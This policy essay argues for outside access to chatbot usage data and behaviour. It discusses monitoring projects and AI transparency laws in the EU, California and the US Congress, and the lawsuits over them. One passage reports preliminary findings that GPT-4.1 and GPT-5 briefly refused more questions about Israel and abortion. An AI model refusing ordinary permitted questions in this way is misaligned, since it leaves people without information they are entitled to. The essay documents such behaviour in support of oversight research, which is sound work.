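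Nicholas, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, gives an example of why data on chatbot use matters. In 2024, after a study found that leading chatbots often gave false information about US elections, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions anywhere in the world. This may have protected voters from errors or cut many off from useful answers. Without data on how many people asked Gemini about elections and what they asked, nobody outside Google could tell which effect was larger.

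Outsiders have tried to build their own collections. For WildChat, the Allen Institute for AI offered free chatbots on a website for machine-learning enthusiasts and asked users twice for consent to publish their conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* calls it probably the best public dataset, but its users were more technically minded than most and included many heavy users. ShareChat consists of conversations that people chose to share by public link, which they are unlikely to do after asking a chatbot about a medical problem or a divorce. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats it only as evidence of what people are willing to make public.

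The AI Observatory, led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate, tries to combine such sources. Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, reports that it brings together 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models, taken from seven existing datasets that researchers had collected with users' consent between 2023 and 2025. Reuel complains that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' own reports. The Observatory is a first step toward such a source, but it averages fewer than 500 conversations per model, and each group in Anthropic's pilot had about ten times as many conversations as the whole Observatory. ChatGPT alone has roughly 900 million users a week, according to David.

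Small independent datasets can still correct AI companies' accounts of how people use their products. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) examined individual conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They sorted them with OpenAI's own classification scheme so that the results would be comparable with its published totals. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as paid work. Other researchers can redo the analysis from this data, which they can't do from the companies' summaries.

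Surveys offer another check, because they don't depend on chat records. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) cites a survey of American workers by Bick, Blandin and Deming in which the top 5% of tasks accounted for 19% of AI use at work. In chat data, the figure was 57%. The two methods measure use differently, and workers may misremember what they did. But a government that relied only on chat data might conclude that AI heavily affects a few kinds of work and barely affects the rest, which is not what the workers reported. However, surveys cannot show what a chatbot told anyone, and the third premise mostly holds for usage data.

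### Asking the same question every week

The third premise is much weaker for chatbot behaviour, and Metaxa and Engler build their proposal on this. They want researchers to put the same questions to many chatbots daily or weekly and keep the answers. This record would belong to the researchers, and no company could close it, although one could make it harder to continue.

AI researchers already audit chatbots, but usually at a single point in time. Metaxa and Engler give several reasons why one audit is not enough. Companies change their models and the hidden instructions that guide them, sometimes without an announcement. Answers disappear, so a researcher who didn't ask a question last month cannot find out how the chatbot would have replied. The same model may behave differently in another product, because each product adds its own filters. Many chatbots also store facts about their users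 and adapt their answers to each person.

Their own project, AI Watchman, asks chatbots about hundreds of topics each week. In August 2025, it recorded what may have been a substantial rise in how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused requests related to Israel. A month later, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 began to refuse more questions about abortion, and the rate returned to normal a week later. These results are preliminary, and the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI changed anything on purpose. Still, a single audit in July or October would have missed both episodes.

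Researchers need to ask each question repeatedly because a chatbot's replies are partly random. Based on their preliminary research, Metaxa and Engler recommend 15 to 25 runs per prompt. Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain question 30% of the time. A researcher who asks it once this week and once next week will get one refusal and one answer 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), and may report a change where there was none. With 20 runs, the measured refusal rate will almost always fall between 10% and 50%. That is precise enough to distinguish this chatbot from one that nearly always refuses, but not to detect a rise from 30% to 40% on a single question. Detecting changes that small requires many questions. If the rate were 30% on each of 300 questions, 20 runs of each would measure the overall rate to within about one percentage point.

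The cost of monitoring rises quickly, since asking five chatbots 300 questions 20 times a week takes about 1.56 million queries a year in one language. Metaxa and Engler call cost the most immediate obstacle and ask AI companies to make research cheaper. That would make researchers partly dependent on the companies again, which monitoring was meant to avoid. Metaxa and Engler also fear that hostile companies will take legal action, and want lawmakers to protect researchers who do this work.

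Monitoring also cannot show what real users see. A test account has no history, so a chatbot may answer it differently than it would answer someone whose job, location and opinions it has stored. Monitoring cannot measure reach either. It could establish that a chatbot gives the wrong polling date in three answers out of ten, but only the company's logs record how many voters asked.

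## What would AI transparency laws have to require?

A law that could have prevented the loss of CrowdTangle would give people outside a company a right to its data and set a minimum standard for that access. As of December 2026, most AI transparency laws only require companies to publish documents about their models or answer to a regulator. The main exception is the EU's DSA, whose rules on researcher access will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027, though it is unclear how much of ChatGPT they will cover.

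### Four kinds of duty

A "transparency law" can impose at least four different duties, which benefit different people:

| Duty | What the company must do | Who benefits directly | Would it have saved CrowdTangle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Post reports or summaries about its systems | Anyone who reads them | No |
| Regulator access | Open its systems and records to a public authority | The authority | No |
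| Researcher access | Give data to qualified outsiders | Academics, non-profits and, if the law includes them, journalists | Only in a strong form |
| Safe harbour | Tolerate good-faith research that it has not approved | Anyone able to study the system without the company's help | No, but it would have made a substitute easier to build |

Requiring companies to publish information can reveal a good deal. The DSA made X report its number of moderators by language, which showed that over 2,000 had English as their primary language but at most two had Polish, Dutch or Hebrew. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, gives this example but also notes that social media companies rarely let outsiders check what they publish. Published reports also don't let readers investigate their own questions, as CrowdTangle did. Nobody could have used X's report to find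 out which rumours were spreading in Polish.

A regulator with access to Facebook's systems could have seen the reach data that executives kept from reporters. But the PolitiFact reporter who spotted the Wayfair conspiracy theory would still have lost his alerts.

Of these duties, only researcher access could have kept something like CrowdTangle available. The DSA's version did not, because it doesn't require platforms to keep any particular tool and it leaves out commercial newsrooms. A stronger law would have given journalists access and barred Meta from closing CrowdTangle until a regulator had approved its replacement.

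A safe harbour protects people who collect the evidence themselves, and X's lawsuit over scraped posts shows why they might need one. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that appeal judges seemed sceptical of X's attempt to revive its claims against two non-profits. Even if X loses, the non-profits have had to defend themselves in two courts. Chatbot researchers would also need protection from account suspensions, because a company can end a study by suspending the researcher's account. Researchers doing weekly monitoring like that proposed by Metaxa and Engler need both protections more than they need data from the company.

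### What the first AI laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish information and gives regulators access to their models. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, using a European Commission template. That duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

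California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the summary's twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, how large they are, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes New York's RAISE Act as similar.

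None of these laws gives outside researchers a right of access. The documents they require describe what went into a model or how its maker manages risk. They do not cover what people ask a chatbot or what it answers, and this usage data is where the comparison with CrowdTangle is strongest.

### How developers have complied

Few developers had met the EU's duty by March 2026. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only a handful of published summaries and assessed five. Four passed, including Hugging Face's for SmolLM and Swiss AI's for Apertus, which earned top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary, although some large companies had written a paragraph or two about training data in other documents.

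Four passes out of five is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because developers who publish before anyone can punish them are likely to be the most willing. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the large companies were taking advantage of the gap before enforcement. Their review covers the period when the duty carried no penalty, and companies may behave differently now that the Commission can fine them.

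OpenAI's record in California was better, at least formally. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted AB 2013 disclosures by January 2026, but found OpenAI's particularly general. OpenAI's disclosure sorts the data for all its systems into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and information from users. In *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, Popular AI (2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, trained on one of her drawings. xAI's summary might tell her where and when the company got its data, but AB 2013 does not require a searchable list of works.

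Two differences may explain why OpenAI complied in California first. AB 2013 does not specify how detailed a summary must be, while the EU requires a template. And although AB 2013 sets no penalty, California could probably have sued under its unfair competition law from the start.

Supporters of AB 2013 sometimes defend it with examples that call for more than a summary. Whitmer and Rashkovich point out in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026) that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind an early text-to-image model. They found it because they could inspect the dataset itself. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a brief by AI researchers warns that undisclosed data can conceal "benchmark contamination", meaning that a model was trained on the tests used to grade it. A high-level summary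 is unlikely to reveal either problem, so both examples are better arguments for researcher access than for publishing summaries.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. It was the first AI chatbot to be given this designation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service creates, undergo annual audits and open internal data to vetted researchers. Olaizola Rosenblat notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026) that OpenAI will choose its own auditors.

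The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no web search, and the Commission has not decided whether the designation covers them. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission agrees, vetted researchers could ask for data on how ChatGPT answers people who confide in it about their health. Otherwise, they may get little more than data on how ChatGPT selects and cites websites.

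Article 40's two routes will also work differently for a chatbot. On Facebook, the route for public data came closest to replacing CrowdTangle. ChatGPT has no public feed, so the same route covers only what is publicly accessible on its interface. That might help researchers who send ChatGPT automated questions, if regulators decide its answers count as public data. Usage data will almost certainly require the slower route through a national regulator, which includes safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets, as Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains.

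The DSA can also cover AI that a company builds into a service already on the Commission's list. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, draw readers away from news sites. According to a Commission source cited in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different had it been part of a social network, as Grok is. Researchers' rights therefore depend on where a company puts its AI and how many Europeans use it. A stand-alone chatbot with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU is exempt from these duties.

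### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 40. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

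Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a narrower House bill on training data:

| Measure | What it would do | What it would give outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Set up internal safety teams, outside audits and internal controls | Access for auditors whom the companies hire |
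| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules on training data and methods | Published information |
| FRONTIER Act | Create a federal regulator, without binding federal safety standards | Access for the government |
| MONITOR Act | Create a regulator that must approve advanced models before release | Access for the government |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some harms | Access for the government, and claims for people harmed |

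The three larger proposals would all let the government evaluate models and block dangerous ones. That is far more power than any researcher has, and it suits dangers that only someone inside the company can test for. But the public would learn only what the government chose to release. The accord offers even less security, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary audit, just as Meta stopped offering CrowdTangle. Senators Coons and Cassidy's Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would require a tool like CrowdTangle, but they wrote it for social media platforms.

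### Compelled speech and trade secrets

In the United States, a company can challenge a disclosure law under the First Amendment, because forcing it to publish something compels it to speak. On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI challenged the law on this ground. It also argued that the law was too vague and took its trade secrets without compensation.

Whether an AI transparency law survives a free-speech challenge depends largely on which of three tests the courts apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive because the state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. California wants the most lenient test, which most disclosure laws pass if they require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information and impose no undue burden. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, also argued for a relaxed standard in a brief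 described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The third test, intermediate scrutiny, is less strict than xAI's preferred test but stricter than California's. It requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He reasoned that the summaries would help customers compare AI models, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only a temporary block, so even a ruling for California may not end the case.

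In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderated hate speech and misinformation, because it made them address politically fraught topics. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts about their products, not for judgments on contested questions. By that standard AB 2013 is easier to defend than SB 53, which requires companies to discuss risks. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that if a court strikes down AB 2013 on broad First Amendment grounds, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law will be in danger too. A ruling based on vagueness or trade secrets would threaten them less.

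Researcher access may fit the courts' distinction better than some published reports, since it requires a company to hand over records rather than write about a controversy. But companies could still challenge it under the First Amendment. Matt Perault of the venture capital firm a16z notes that the Ninth Circuit has applied the amendment even to reports that only the government would see (Perault, in *AI Model Facts*).

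The trade-secret objection has some force. In a complaint quoted by Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". It argues that even a partial list of sources could help rivals. AB 2013 also covers models released before the legislature passed it, when developers may reasonably have expected secrecy. But California replies that xAI has not identified a particular secret it would have to reveal, and xAI's competitors have published their summaries without apparent harm. SB 53 avoids much of the problem by letting companies redact trade secrets, though this means companies decide first what to hide. Vetted researchers bound to confidentiality could see more than any public summary contains, with less risk to the company.

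### Costs and privacy

Perault argues that disclosure rules favour large companies over start-ups because large companies can afford lawyers and compliance teams. His employer invests in start-ups, so it has a financial interest in lighter rules. He proposes a short fact sheet for each base model, with details such as its release date, supported languages, training data cut-off date and scores on standard tests. Only the base model's developer would have to publish one, which is sensible because a start-up that adapts someone else's model may not know how it was trained. But most of these facts are already easy to find for the leading models, and the sheet would not help anyone study how people use the models.

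The cost objection is strongest against AB 2013, which has no exemption for small companies. It is weaker against SB 53, which covers only frontier developers, and Article 40, which covers only services with at least 45 million users. Cost also doesn't appear to be the main obstacle, since small open-source teams published good versions of the training-data summaries the EU requires, while some of the world's richest companies published none.

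Privacy is a more serious objection to opening usage data. People tell chatbots things they would never post on Facebook, and removing a name does not always hide who wrote a conversation. One answer is data donation, in which users download their chat histories and give them to researchers. A law could require companies to provide complete histories in a usable format, so that they could not quietly end such studies. But donors are self-selected, and many will leave out the conversations that researchers most need.

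Secure research environments like Meta's clean room can cover everyone and are well suited to studying private conversations. In Anthropic's pilot, the outside groups could not read any conversations. A law could improve on this by letting vetted researchers read a small sample inside the secure system, with names removed, to check the automatic categories. This would still expose some users' conversations to strangers, so a regulator should decide whether a study justifies that, as under Article 40(4).
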